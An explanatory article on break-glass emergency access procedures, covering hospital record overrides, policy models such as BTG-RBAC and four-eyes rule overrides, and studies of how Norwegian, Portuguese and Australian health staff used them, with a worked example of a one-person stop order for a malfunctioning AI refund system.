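# Break-glass procedures: acting alone in an emergency when several people must normally approve

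## What does a break-glass procedure bypass, and what replaces it?

A break-glass procedure is a prepared way to bypass a normal access or approval rule in an emergency. It lets one person do at once what would usually need someone else's agreement. In place of that agreement, it alerts others, records a reason and leads to a review afterwards. Hospitals use such procedures for patient records, and companies use them for the accounts that control their computer systems. In principle, such a procedure could also let one person halt an AI system that is doing damage, even if the organisation running it normally wants several people to agree first.

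A doctor on a night shift may need an unconscious patient's genetic test results when the hospital opens them only to a short list of specialists, and the colleague who could add the doctor to that list is asleep at home. Without an emergency path, the doctor must treat the patient without the results or start making calls. A break-glass procedure shows the doctor a warning and opens the results once the doctor confirms that this is an emergency. *A Case Study of Break the Glass in Healthcare* describes a working system for genetic information. The software warns staff that they lack authorisation but lets them override the restriction in an emergency, and they know that they will have to justify each override later.

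### The check that the doctor fails

A person must pass two separate checks to open a file. In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of Google's book on security and reliability, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues define authentication as verifying the identity of a user or process. Authorisation is the decision whether to permit what that user has asked for. The doctor passes authentication because the password works, but fails authorisation because the doctor's name is not on the list.

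For riskier actions, an organisation can also require multi-party approval, which means at least one other authorised person must agree before the action goes ahead. The number of approvals required is called the quorum, such as three approvals from five named people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes a two-person version in its catalogue of security controls as "dual authorization".

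A second person may catch an error, such as a mistyped command or the wrong patient's name. Requiring a second approval also hinders dishonest insiders, who need an accomplice or a request plausible enough to get past a colleague, and outsiders with a stolen credential, who have to take over another account. Barrett and colleagues give all of these as reasons for the practice, but they also describe how it fails. If all the approvers work on the same centrally managed computers, an attacker who can break into one can probably break into several. An engineer may also not dare to refuse a manager who is standing at the desk. Unless people can say no, they write, the system is of little value. NIST's guidance, which myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* reproduces, suggests rotating the approvers' duties to reduce the risk of collusion.

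### From fire alarms to emergency accounts

*Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass* (Brucker and Petritsch, 2009) traces the name to fire alarms behind a glass cover. Anyone can break the cover, but nobody does so by accident, and the broken glass remains as evidence.

Brucker and Petritsch trace the computing version to a white paper by trade associations of medical-equipment makers in the United States, Europe and Japan, the Joint NEMA/COCIR/JIRA Security and Privacy Committee's *Break-Glass* (2004). It dealt with scanners and other devices that collect medical data, and with hospital information systems. Its purpose was to let operators in when normal authentication was not working or when they could not complete it. The solution was the emergency account, a powerful account that nobody uses until normal access fails. Brucker and Petritsch summarise the method in four steps:

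1. Prepare the accounts. The hospital creates them in advance, which gives staff time to think about what each account may do and what audit trail it will leave.
2. Distribute them. Staff need the details quickly when the moment comes. The hospital can put them on a printed page, a magnetic-stripe card, a smart card or a token.
3. Monitor their use. Someone examines the audit trails regularly for any sign of an emergency account, and the system can also alert the security administrator as soon as one becomes active.
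4. Clean up. The hospital follows a set procedure after each use. A sensible one would at least replace any password that somebody has now read.

The second step is awkward in practice, because staff may be unable to get a card locked in a manager's office at three in the morning, but taping it to a monitor would let any visitor use it. Brucker and Petritsch add that an organisation should write its ordinary access rules so that staff seldom need the emergency path. By that standard, if staff on a ward override the same restriction every night, the restriction is probably wrong. The two also proposed writing overrides into the access rules themselves, which would remove the need for prepared accounts.

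### What US law requires

The security rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US health-privacy law, requires hospitals to establish, and implement as needed, "procedures for obtaining necessary electronic protected health information during ...". eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* marks these procedures "Required", but automatic logoff and encryption only "Addressable", which leaves an organisation some room to justify an alternative.

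The requirement leaves the design open and does not mention a second approver, a stated reason or a deadline for review. Other parts of the same section also affect overrides. A hospital must give every user a unique identifier, verify the identity of anyone seeking access, and have some means to record and examine activity in its systems. A shared emergency account fits poorly with the unique identifier, since the log may show that someone used the account without showing who. The separate HIPAA privacy rule does not specifically require a break-glass screen on all records of hospital employees who are also patients, according to the American Medical Association's *Are restrictions requiring “break-the-glass” EHR functionality to access employees’ patient records necessary*.

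The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has proposed firmer requirements in the Federal Register's *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025). Hospitals would need both written and technical procedures for emergency access, and would have to review and test them at least once every 12 months. The proposal is not law, and the existing rule applies for now, according to HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM*. The department had aimed to issue a final rule in May 2026, but it has since reclassified the rule as a long-term action with a target of July 2027, according to *The Security Snooze Button* (2026), a post by the EHR Association, a trade group for makers of health-record software.

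### Three purposes under one name

People use "break-glass" for at least three different jobs, and a design that suits one of them can be a poor fit for another.

The night doctor wants to skip an approval that would take too long. The computers work, and the system has identified the doctor. Sometimes the skipped approval is the patient's consent. HEALTHeLINK's *Break the Glass Training Guide* (2026) explains that providers using western New York's health information exchange normally need a patient's affirmative consent to see the data, with an exception for emergency patients who are unable to consent. RIQI's *Temporary Emergency Access* describes a similar exception in Rhode Island's exchange. Clinical staff there must attest to an emergency each time they open a record this way, their access may not outlast the emergency, and the provider must notify the patient as soon as is feasible.

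Recovering from a lockout is a different problem, and it is the one the 2004 white paper addresses. In a lockout, a failure keeps legitimate administrators from getting in. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a bad update that makes an authorisation system wrongly refuse large numbers of people. Engineers then need to bypass the system to repair it. Their right to do so isn't in doubt, but the machinery that would normally confirm their identity, and perhaps log their actions, may be the part that has broken. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend other protections. Very few people should be able to use the mechanism, they should test it regularly, and for some networks it should work only from "panic rooms" with extra physical security.

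Other emergency actions stop something dangerous and, like pulling a fire alarm, give the person who takes them no access to anything. A stop order, a command that halts an AI system or part of it, need not let its sender read data or change settings. Misuse can still harm people who may depend on the halted system, but that harm is different from a leaked medical file. NIST has changed its guidance on how far urgent safety actions should be exempt from the two-person rule. An older version, preserved in Tenable's *AC-3(2)*, said that organisations do not require dual authorisation when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. The current version only tells them to consider the risk of requiring it in such cases. NIST's *SP 800-53* also lists "Audited Override of Access Control Mechanisms" as a control separate from dual authorisation.

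In practice, the same kind of account often serves several of these purposes. IDSA's *Break Glass Accounts*, from an industry body for identity security, recommends one for sign-in outages, failures of the second login factor and the response to a ransomware attack. This may be convenient, but an account that can repair a broken sign-in system can do almost anything, which is far more power than a person needs to halt one process. The term "break-glass" is also used for routine access. In the Australian state of Victoria, Clinicians Health Channel's *Break Glass Protection* gives users a list of reasons that includes "Emergency Situation" but also "Current Patient", "Referred Patient" and "Supervisor's Request". The number of break-glass events in a system like that is therefore a poor measure of how many emergencies there were.

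### Approval comes before the harm

Whatever the purpose, the override replaces a check beforehand with checks afterwards, all of which depend on the record. *Extraordinary User Access (Break the Glass) Security Audit Trigger*, part of a model from the health-data standards body HL7, lists what a records system must capture each time someone successfully breaks the glass: the organisation, the system, the triggering event, the date and time, the network address and the rationale. The system must also capture the user's identity, but only "if known".

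Suppose now that the doctor has no patient to treat and wants to read a neighbour's file. A colleague whose approval the doctor needed could refuse. An alert reaches the security officer only once the file is open, so although the officer might cut the session short, the doctor has already seen the first page. An after-the-fact review, which checks whether an override was justified, may end the doctor's career a month later, but it can't make the neighbour's results private again. Relying on later checks gives up less protection when someone can reverse the action. If a person halts a computer system for no good reason, others can restart it, and the damage is limited to the effects of the interruption.

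The later checks also work better against some of the dangers that a second person guards against than others. An employee who expects colleagues to read the log has a reason to behave. A thief using that employee's password has less reason to worry, because the thief has no job to lose and the employee will be questioned first. The prospect of review doesn't prevent honest mistakes, because people don't know they are making them, but a reviewer may find a mistake in time to repair it. All of this depends on somebody reading the log carefully. Barrett and colleagues warn that without a culture of careful auditing, reviews can become rubber stamps and overrides can become routine.

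### Refusing a real emergency, admitting a false one

Every design of this kind can refuse someone who faces a real emergency or admit someone who does not. Engineers call a system "fail-open" if it allows access when something fails, and "fail-closed" if it refuses access. *Healthcare fail-open vs fail-closed* (2013) compares the fail-open choice to an emergency exit. The door will open, but using it when there is no emergency has consequences. According to the post, many of the cases that call for a fail-open system involve human safety.

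An invented example shows how a quorum trades one error for the other. Suppose a hospital has five approvers. At night each has a 30 per cent chance of answering within ten minutes, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being dishonest or having lost control of a credential. Assume these chances are independent.

| Approvals required | Chance that enough approvers answer in time | Chance that enough approvers are compromised |
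|---|---|---|
| One of five | 83% | 4.9% |
| Three of five | 16% | 0.001% |

Requiring three approvals instead of one makes a corrupt approval thousands of times less likely, but it also blocks action in most real emergencies. Both results are probably worse in practice, because approvers' chances of being unavailable or compromised are not independent. They sleep at the same hours and often use the same kind of computer.

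A break-glass procedure nearly eliminates wrong refusals, since the doctor no longer depends on anyone answering. But anyone who holds a suitable credential can declare a false emergency, and the alert and the review then have to limit the damage. Whether the procedure is worthwhile depends on how much harm each mistake can do. When a patient is unconscious, wrongly refusing access to their file can be fatal, while wrongly granting it exposes one file. Wrongly granting access to an account that can delete every record in the hospital could harm thousands of patients, while a refusal may only delay a repair.

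## How is an override written into an access policy?

An organisation can write the override into its access rules instead of keeping a separate emergency account. The software then recognises an emergency request and attaches conditions to it. Computer scientists have proposed several methods since the late 1990s. Most of these relax the limits on who may act, and only a few deal with a rule that two people must act together.

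### Allow first, correct later

Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, started from the risk of keeping someone out, whereas security designers usually think about the risk of letting someone in. In Povey's example, an employee comes in early to print a proposal before a deadline and finds that someone has changed the printer's configuration. The administrator can't be found. The employee normally wouldn't have permission to edit the configuration file, but refusing it now means missing the deadline.

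Povey calls an action "questionable" when the employee lacks the privilege for it but may have a good reason to take it. Actions are legitimate if the rules explicitly allow them and dangerous if the rules explicitly forbid them. A conventional system permits only legitimate actions. Povey's "optimistic" system also permits questionable ones, records them, and lets an administrator decide afterwards whether to reverse them.

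Povey allows an override only for actions that someone can undo, because letting the user do anything would be reckless. Each action needs a compensating transaction, a procedure that returns the data to a valid state. The system must also authenticate the user, check that an administrator has authorised that user for the action, and record everything needed to reverse it in a log that nobody can edit. Povey's prototype for the Solaris operating system copies a file before the user changes it and afterwards stores the differences, so that an administrator can restore the original.

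Povey thought the approach suited time-critical work such as health care better than accounting, where the danger of fraud is too great. Health care seems only a partial fit, since an administrator can restore an altered record but can't undo the fact that someone read it. Even changes may be hard to undo. If a user loosens the protection on a system's password file, an intruder may get in before anyone restores the file, and restoring it will not remove the intruder.

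### A third answer besides yes and no

Many organisations use role-based access control (RBAC), in which permissions are attached to roles such as "junior physician" and anyone who holds a role gets its permissions. A program called the decision engine compares each request with the policy and returns "grant" or "deny". A second program, the enforcement point, then allows or blocks access to the records accordingly.

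Ferreira, Chadwick and colleagues (2009), in *How to securely break into RBAC*, added a third answer, "break the glass". It means that the user does not have access but can get it by choosing to override. Their model, BTG-RBAC, works as follows:

1. A doctor asks to open a record, and the enforcement point passes the request to the decision engine.
2. The engine finds that the doctor's role has no ordinary permission, but that the policy allows the role to override. It returns "break the glass".
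3. The application asks whether the doctor wants to go ahead, and warns that the doctor will have to answer for it.
4. If the doctor agrees, the engine grants access and attaches obligations, which are things the system must do when it grants access.

The policy's author chooses the obligations. Chadwick's *Break the Glass policies*, a message to the group that maintains the standard access-rule language XACML, lists an audit entry, an email to the user's manager and a reset of the broken glass after 30 minutes. In a hospital trial in Porto, nearly half of the doctors turned back when they saw the warning screen.

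The reset requires a decision engine that keeps information between requests. An engine that treats every request as new can't determine whether the doctor broke the glass ten minutes ago or whether the half hour is up. Chadwick's team solved this by wrapping an existing XACML engine in software that stored the state of the glass.

Chadwick wanted XACML to include the third answer as standard. Another member of the group, Rich Levinson, replied that a 2008 demonstration had worked without it. In that demonstration, the system refused the user, who then repeated the request with an emergency permission attached. Chadwick objected that an application would have no way to determine when a second attempt was worthwhile, and that always making one would waste time. Levinson had also suggested attaching a note about the override to the refusal, which seems to meet that objection. The user has the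 same choice either way, so the disagreement was mostly about engineering convenience.

### Putting policies in order

BTG-RBAC marks individual permissions as breakable. Brucker and Petritsch instead order whole policies by how much they permit. They write *p* ⊑ *p′* ("*p* refines *p′*") when *p′* allows every sequence of events that *p* allows, which makes *p* at least as strict as *p′*. The strictest possible policy allows nothing, and the loosest allows everything. Some policies can't be ordered this way. For example, if one policy lets only nurses open a file and another lets only pharmacists open it, neither is stricter.

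The regular policy, *p*<sub>reg</sub>, is the policy for normal times. An emergency level is any other policy that *p*<sub>reg</sub> refines, so it permits everything *p*<sub>reg</sub> permits and more. Authorised people can switch emergency levels on or off while the system is running, but the regular policy is always on.

When a request arrives, the software checks the active policies in order, from the regular one to the loosest. It stops at the first policy that allows the request and applies that policy's obligations. If none does, it refuses the request. This order selects the least permissive policy that allows the request, so a doctor with ordinary permission never sees a warning screen, and one who needs only a mild exception doesn't set off the alarms meant for a disaster.

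The rule doesn't determine which level applies when two active levels both allow a request and are equally far from the regular policy, with neither stricter than the other. The choice then depends on how a programmer happened to sort them. The doctor gets access either way, but one level might require an email to the manager and the other only a log entry.

Brucker and Petritsch treat the user's confirmation as an obligation too. In their example, only patients can change their own records in normal times. At a low emergency level, any user can read any record if they confirm the override and the system logs it in detail. An organisation could leave out the confirmation during a major disaster. But the enforcement point must refuse a request if it can't fulfil every obligation attached to the decision.

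Under this design, switching on an emergency level never takes away an existing right. Some organisations need to take rights away in a crisis, and Brucker and Petritsch describe a variant for them. It grants a request only if the regular policy allows it and no active emergency policy forbids it.

### Overriding the four-eyes rule

A two-person rule is harder to override than a list of authorized people because it restricts a combination of actions. For example, a hospital may allow two senior physicians to both write and confirm treatment plans, but forbid either of them from doing both for the same patient. This is the four-eyes rule, a form of multi-party approval with two people. *Model-driven specification and enforcement of RBAC break-glass policies* (Schefer-Wenzl and Strembeck, 2014) works out what it means to override this rule.

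Their example is a hospital process with four tasks. A physician examines the patient, and the same physician then draws up a treatment plan. A different physician confirms the plan, after which treatment can begin. Junior physicians may do everything except confirm, which takes a senior physician. The confirmation must also meet certain conditions, which Schefer-Wenzl and Strembeck call a context constraint. They describe three emergencies in which the process gets stuck at the confirmation:

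| Emergency | What blocks the treatment | What the override permits |
|---|---|---|
| No senior physician is available | Only senior physicians may confirm | A junior physician confirms |
| Only one senior physician is available | The planner and the confirmer must be different people | The same physician plans and confirms |
| The conditions for confirming can't be met | The context constraint | The physician confirms anyway |

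When no senior physician is available, the hospital must give someone else a permission they normally lack. It can grant the permission to a whole role, such as all junior physicians, or to one named person with the necessary skill. When one senior physician is available, that person is already entitled to do both tasks, so the software only has to drop the requirement that two different people do them.

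The software keeps overrides separate from ordinary work so that nobody can use one by accident. When a physician overrides, the software records the physician and the role, marks the task as "broken", and starts a review. The whole process then counts as broken too, and the history shows who carried out each broken task.

Normally, the formal rule requires different people to carry out the two tasks. Once a task is broken, the rule requires only that the people be either different or the same, which is always true. Schefer-Wenzl and Strembeck rewrite the rules on roles and context in the same way, so one override lifts all of these restrictions on the task. Under their definitions, a junior physician who steps in because no senior physician is on duty could also confirm a plan they wrote themselves. A hospital that wanted to waive seniority but still have a second person confirm the plan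 would have to add its own rule.

Another workflow model, W-RBAC, is more selective. It gives each constraint a priority and lets people override constraints according to their level of responsibility. A hospital could use it to let any physician waive a minor condition, but only a department head waive the requirement for a second opinion.

Schefer-Wenzl and Strembeck's basic model does not check whether there is an emergency. Someone who holds the override privilege is "free to use this privilege whenever it seems suitable". They argue that abuse is prevented because nobody can override by accident and every override leads to a review. "Prevented" is too strong, because requiring a deliberate step stops accidental overrides but not intentional abuse.

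To review an override, a physician who took no part in the case looks at the override alerts, checks the examination results and assesses the treatment plan. If the plan is sound, the reviewer closes the alerts. Otherwise an investigation begins. This second check comes late, perhaps after the patient has had the treatment. The formal model requires a review for every broken process but sets no deadline for finishing it.

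Schefer-Wenzl and Strembeck criticise optimistic systems like Povey's for the "immense burden" they place on administrators, who must find unreasonable actions and repair the damage. Their own model reduces that burden by marking the cases that need attention and giving the reviewer a procedure, though the reviewer must still carry it out.

The researchers tested their notation by redrawing the emergency processes from a collection of about 30 processes at an Austrian school centre. In the evacuation process, the headmaster normally activates the emergency alarm, but in a real emergency any teacher or pupil may activate it. An outside auditor later checks the override alerts. Three members of the school said in interviews that the diagrams were easy to understand. This is modest evidence that people can read such policies, but it doesn't show how they behave when they can override a rule.

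### How much should the system know about the emergency?

A policy could require some sign of an emergency before it allows an override. But nobody can list every emergency in advance, and the system may lack information about the one in progress. In *Rumpole*, Marinovic, Dulay and Sloman (2014) criticize earlier policy languages for treating missing evidence of an emergency as proof that there is no emergency. In such a language, a rule that allows access only during an emergency will refuse the doctor if the patient's monitor is offline.

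The policy language Rumpole distinguishes four cases: an emergency is confirmed, an emergency is ruled out, information is missing, or information conflicts. Policy authors can therefore write separate rules for uncertain cases. In an earlier thesis on the same model, Marinovic suggests responding to missing or conflicting information with stricter obligations or by involving additional people. The thesis also covers what the system should do when someone accepts an obligation and then fails to fulfil it.

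Schefer-Wenzl and Strembeck show how rules in Rumpole could restrict when an override is allowed. One rule might let a named physician confirm a plan in an emergency only during a night shift, and only if the physician is already authorised to examine patients. Another could waive the four-eyes requirement only if the physician agrees to record a reason. Rumpole can also limit how many overrides each person may use.

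*An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (Muslim and Grégoire, 2026) describes a framework for health records that patients control through consent. It requires more evidence and releases less data. In an emergency, a health professional submits a biometric identification of the patient and readings from medical devices, such as heart rate and blood oxygen. The software works out from the readings which emergencies are present, such as hypoxia or cardiac arrest, and looks up the relevant kinds of record for each in a fixed table. An outside authority checks the request and signs a token that specifies the professional, the patient, the permitted kinds of record and an expiry time. The professional receives only the records that match.

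Muslim and Grégoire simulated six kinds of emergency on artificial records. With 500 items in a patient's record, the system withheld 78 per cent in a trauma case and 93 per cent in a case of low blood sugar. With 1,000 items, the figures were 85.5 and 95.5 per cent. These percentages depend on how the researchers labelled the artificial records. The simulation did not test whether a doctor would have had all the information needed to treat the patient. For example, an old note about a drug reaction would stay hidden if it were filed under the wrong label.

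Limiting an override's scope is useful even without the sensors. BTG-RBAC and the emergency levels mainly determine whether someone gets access, while Muslim and Grégoire's approach also determines how much that person sees. But because their approach requires evidence, a broken sensor or an unreachable authority can cause the kind of wrongful refusal that break-glass procedures exist to avoid.

### A stop order that needs two people

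The same methods can describe a stop order. Imagine a company whose AI system issues refunds to customers. Five operators look after it, and normally two of them must agree before anyone can halt it. The company adds two emergency levels:

| Policy | When it is active | Who may stop the system | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular policy | Always | Any two of the five operators | Log the order |
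| Level 1 | Always | Also the on-call operator alone | Log the order, obtain confirmation and a reason, alert the other operators, open a review |
| Level 2 | When the duty manager switches it on | Also any employee in the control room | All of the above, and alert the head of security |

At three in the morning Ana, the on-call operator, sees the system paying the same refunds over and over. She calls her colleague Ben, who doesn't answer, and then orders a stop alone. The regular policy allows the sequence "Ana approves, Ben approves, the system stops", but not the same sequence without Ben, so under that policy the software would refuse her order. Level 1 allows it. The software asks Ana to confirm and give a reason, logs the order, alerts the other four operators, halts the system and opens a review. If level 2 were also active, level 1 would still apply because it is stricter.

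In Schefer-Wenzl and Strembeck's terms, ordering a stop and confirming it are two tasks that different people must do. When Ana does both, the software marks the confirmation as broken, and someone who wasn't involved reviews it. The company should write the level narrowly, so that it only lets Ana stop the refunds.

Under Brucker and Petritsch's rule, the system refuses a request it would otherwise grant if it can't fulfil an attached obligation. That is reasonable for medical records, because the hospital most wants to avoid someone reading a file without leaving a trace. But under the same rule, a broken mail server would block Ana's order to stop the refunds, because the system couldn't send the required alerts. The company would do better to require only the confirmation, the reason and a local log entry before the stop, and to let the software keep trying to send the alerts afterwards.

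A 30-minute time limit on Ana's override ends her power to issue further orders alone, but the system stays halted. The company must decide separately whether the stop should ever lapse.

### Who switches the level on, and what if the engine is down?

Somebody has to decide when an emergency level becomes active. Brucker and Petritsch use a separate policy to name the people who may switch levels on and off. This doesn't solve the problem, because employees may now have to wait for one of these people instead of the usual approvers. For example, employees in the control room have to wait if only the duty manager can activate level 2 and the duty manager is asleep.

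A company can avoid the wait by leaving a level on permanently, as with level 1, but then the only evidence of an emergency is the word of the person who wants to act. It could instead let software activate the level, as in a design Schefer-Wenzl and Strembeck describe, where users can't trigger the emergency policies at all. This removes the dependence on anyone's word, but it works only for emergencies that the designers foresaw and the sensors can detect. For Ana's order, a permanently active level held by very few people looks most dependable. Whoever can edit the policy could add more people to that level, so the company would have to guard changes to the policy at least as closely as the stop itself.

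A more basic problem is that an override in the policy needs a working decision engine. It can replace an emergency account for the doctor on the night shift, whose request reaches the engine and is refused. In a lockout, the engine may return nothing, not even an offer to break the glass. These designs also assume that the system can identify the user, so a failed login service would block the override too. Muslim and Grégoire acknowledge that their framework depends on trusted central infrastructure.

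Organisations therefore still keep emergency credentials that work when the usual systems don't. A stop order needs a similar path outside the engine, especially if the AI system runs on the same computers and could bring the engine down with it. A switch that cuts the system's power or network connection would do, but someone would have to build a separate way to collect Ana's reason and alert her colleagues.

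## What happened when hospitals let staff override controls?

Hospitals have used break-glass procedures long enough for researchers to study how staff use them. In the most closely studied cases, staff overrode controls mainly to do ordinary work, and managers seldom examined the results. Most of the evidence concerns access to patient records, but some concerns drug cabinets, where an override skips a pharmacist's check. Overriding a drug cabinet is closer to overriding multi-party approval, because it removes another person from the decision.

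### Norway: exceptions for everyday work

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital record system that let staff override the normal rules, and found the overrides "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions".

Norwegian hospitals have mostly tied access to a person's role and department, so a nurse can open the records of patients on the nurse's own ward. But patients move between wards and colleagues ask each other for advice, so staff also need ways around the rule. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a master's thesis on access to patient records, describes two. The first, a general exception, covers lawful, normal reading that the software didn't anticipate, and the user picks a reason from a list. The second, emergency access, is meant only for real emergencies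 and usually has more safeguards. The user has to give a reason and re-enter a password, may have to repeat the process for each part of the record, and loses access after a set time. Under the Norwegian health sector's code of conduct for information security, a hospital must follow up every emergency access as an incident.

Rostad continued the work in a doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009). According to Hystad, Rostad's analysis found that staff at eight hospitals in central Norway used the general exception 54,096 times and emergency access 67 times in one month. Hystad gives these as 17 per cent and 0.07 per cent of all record openings. They can't both be shares of the same total, since the first implies about 318,000 openings and the second about 96,000. One of the figures may refer to something else, such as patients. Even so, staff clearly used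 the general exception as part of their daily routine and rarely used emergency access.

Hystad also obtained logs from Sørlandet Hospital in southern Norway for August and September 2013. The hospital had recently tied access more closely to treatment, so that a decision about a patient's care, such as a referral or a planned visit, opened the record to the staff involved. Staff still used exceptions 33,577 times in those two months.

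| Reason recorded | Uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Internal control or quality assurance | 10,031 | 30% |
| Enquiry from the patient's clinician | 6,733 | 20% |
| Follow-up work | 4,844 | 14% |
| Documents for public bodies, legal bodies and insurers | 4,375 | 13% |
| Enquiry from the patient | 3,091 | 9% |
| Emergency access | 180 | 0.5% |
| Everything else | 4,323 | 13% |

Many of these exceptions were for office work. The hospital's 588 secretaries accounted for about 11,700, a third of the total, averaging 19.9 each. Its 452 senior physicians accounted for about 3,400, averaging 7.6 each.

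### A log too long to read

Rostad and Edsberg concluded that searching the log for misuse was not feasible because the log was too large and the reasons recorded in it were either standard phrases or uninformative.

By a rough estimate, checking one month's exceptions at Sørlandet would take about 1,400 hours, or the full working time of about nine people, if a reviewer needed five minutes for each. Checking only the emergency accesses would take less than eight hours. In their master's thesis, *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, Magnussen and Stavik simulated the workload at a fictional hospital. They found that a complete audit was unfeasible at a large hospital and that checking even a few per cent of the entries was a very large job.

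If staff recorded better reasons, reviewers could skip most entries. Hystad cites a 2008 study at Rikshospitalet in Oslo, which found that a third of the most frequent users of the exception did not consciously choose a reason. At Sørlandet, users complained that their real reason was often missing from the list. The 10,031 entries for "quality assurance" may therefore include a good deal of other work, and a snooping employee could choose the same reason.

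Some hospital staff read patients' records without a professional reason. Hystad cites a 2008 survey of 395 Norwegian doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers, in which 17.6 per cent admitted doing so at least once. In a later survey of 264 staff at Oslo University Hospital, the figure was 13.6 per cent. The surveys don't show how many of these people used an override. Many may have had ordinary access to the files, since about half of the Oslo respondents agreed at least slightly that they could read about patients they weren't responsible for.

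Logging can also deter staff from reading information they should read. In the 2008 survey, 5.1 per cent said they had at least once avoided reading such information because the log could identify them. In Oslo, 14.7 per cent agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading it. A hospital that makes overrides feel riskier to staff may therefore protect privacy but worsen patients' treatment.

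Software can shorten the list of entries to check. In a pilot at Oslo University Hospital, a program scored about 7.3 million record openings by how far they departed from normal patterns. It gave 150 of them an especially high score, and the hospital's clinical managers followed up 29 of those. These numbers are manageable, but Hystad doesn't report how many of the 29 were misuse, and the pilot could not measure how much misuse received a low score. Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, compared several methods on simulated logs. About a third of the entries that the most precise method flagged were false alarms in one set-up, and almost none were in another. Simulated snoopers behave as their designers expect, so these results are weak evidence of how well the methods would work in a real hospital.

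### The warning screen in Porto

The Porto warning screen mentioned earlier covered far fewer documents, the genetic reports at Hospital S. João. Portuguese law restricts access to genetic information, and the hospital's ethics commission approved 11 doctors to open the reports freely. Other doctors had to choose or write a reason to get past the warning. *A Case Study of Break the Glass in Healthcare* covers 15 weeks in 2009, when doctors tried to open genetic reports 471 times. Doctors outside the approved group made 385 of these attempts. They went ahead 208 times and turned back 177 times, including 21 times when they closed the browser.

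The 46 per cent figure for turning back refers to attempts, not people. Of the 130 outside doctors in the study, 83 went ahead at least once and 98 turned back at least once, so at least 51 did both. Some may have decided case by case, while others may have mistaken the warning for a software error and tried again, which the researchers suggest happened in the early weeks.

The researchers also compared the 15 weeks with the same period in 2008, before the warning existed. They report a significant fall in the share of genetic reports accessed, from 21 to 14 per cent. The share accessed by doctors outside the group fell from 17 to 11 per cent. This comparison is weak because the number of reports tripled between the two periods.

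| | 2008, no warning | 2009, with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic reports in the system | 1,093 | 3,274 |
| Outside doctors who tried to open one | 72 | 130 |
| Attempts by outside doctors | About 190 | 385 |
| Attempts that ended with an open report | About 190 | 208 |

The 2008 counts in the last two rows are calculated from the published percentage. Outside doctors appear to have opened about as many genetic reports after the warning as before it. The percentage fell because the total number of reports had grown much larger. Many of these reports were more than a year old by 2009, and doctors probably had less reason to look at them. The number of outside doctors trying to open a report also nearly doubled, so the warning was not the only difference between the two periods.

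The 177 attempts that ended at the warning are better evidence, because in each one a doctor asked for a report and then gave it up. But nobody checked why. The procedure worked if a curious doctor thought again, and failed if a doctor who needed the result was afraid to click, but both cases look the same in the log.

Doctors who overrode the control most often said that they needed the information urgently, a reason the researchers thought too vague. About a third wrote their own reason. Another common answer was that the doctor should already have been in the approved group. This complaint about the rule is useful because the hospital could check whether the doctor was right and, if so, add the name to the list.

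Each week the system emailed the doctors' superiors a summary of overrides and attempts that stopped at the warning. The 385 attempts averaged about 26 a week across the whole hospital, so a superior could realistically read every entry and ask about unusual ones. The study doesn't report whether anyone did, and it leaves the question of whether doctors really had to justify themselves to future research.

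### Australia: rare overrides that clinics missed

Even a short log may go unread. My Health Record, Australia's national system, holds online health summaries for most of the population. Patients can lock their record with a code, but health workers can use an emergency function to open it anyway. The law allows this to lessen or prevent a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety when getting the patient's consent is unreasonable or impracticable, or to deal with a serious threat to the public.

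Health workers used the emergency access function in Australia's My Health Record system, which holds more than 23 million records, 6,557 times in 2022. For *My Health Record Emergency Access* (2024), the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the country's privacy regulator, surveyed 150 general practices and 150 pharmacies. The central log showed that staff at each had used the function at least once in 2022, and 272 of the organisations replied.

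Of the 222 organisations that answered a question about their own use of emergency access, 65 per cent said there had been none. Only 37 gave the right number. Fewer than 13 per cent of the respondents reviewed their access logs, and 28 per cent kept a record of each emergency access. All but one of those records appeared to be incomplete. Although 89 organisations had a policy on keeping such records, almost half of them didn't keep any.

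Most of these organisations had seven or fewer people with access to the system, so managers were not overwhelmed with entries. The problem may be that the alert went to the Australian Digital Health Agency and often, it seems, not to the manager, who could easily have asked the pharmacist in person. The agency runs the system, is notified automatically of each use, and can ask an organisation to explain itself.

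The extent of misuse is harder to determine. More than 63 per cent of respondents gave no reason that matched the emergency rule, but that figure includes many who said their organisation never used the function or who didn't know why it had. Another 65 organisations said the patient had consented, which can make the access lawful without making it an emergency. Just 14 respondents, or 5 per cent, gave only unauthorised reasons. OAIC suspects under-reporting with good reason, because people who don't know about an override can't report that it was improper.

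Sixteen organisations said they had found possible or actual misuse. The law required them to tell both the agency and the regulator, OAIC, but only six said they had told the agency and five the regulator. OAIC could confirm three of those five reports. After the survey, some participants reviewed their past use, including cases that might have been improper. The survey seems to have prompted these reviews, which the automatic notice had not done.

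The survey relied on people's memory of events up to 20 months earlier, and OAIC deliberately included organisations with a higher privacy risk. But the mismatch with the central log is too large for forgetfulness alone to explain. Of the record studies, this one is the closest to a stop order, which a company would probably use a few times a year at most. The company's log would probably be readable, but the problem would be an alert that reaches somebody who doesn't know what happened and has no particular duty to find out.

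### Should every employee's record carry a warning?

Some American hospitals put a break-glass prompt on the records of all employees who are also patients, and often on those of their families, to keep curious colleagues out. The American Medical Association argues against doing this by default in *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?* Clinicians outside the patient's care team must enter extra authentication information and a specific reason each time, which takes time from other patients. The association would let employees ask for the restriction and otherwise leave it off. It sees a use for the prompts when people outside the health system open sensitive records.

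The association seems right about the harm of indiscriminate warnings. A clinician who sees the prompt every day for legitimate work will probably learn to click through it, even on the day it matters. But the association doesn't measure the time lost, and it represents the doctors who have to do the clicking. Its alternative also depends on employees knowing they can ask and doing so before they become ill, so a new employee who arrives unconscious in the emergency department will have no extra protection from colleagues.

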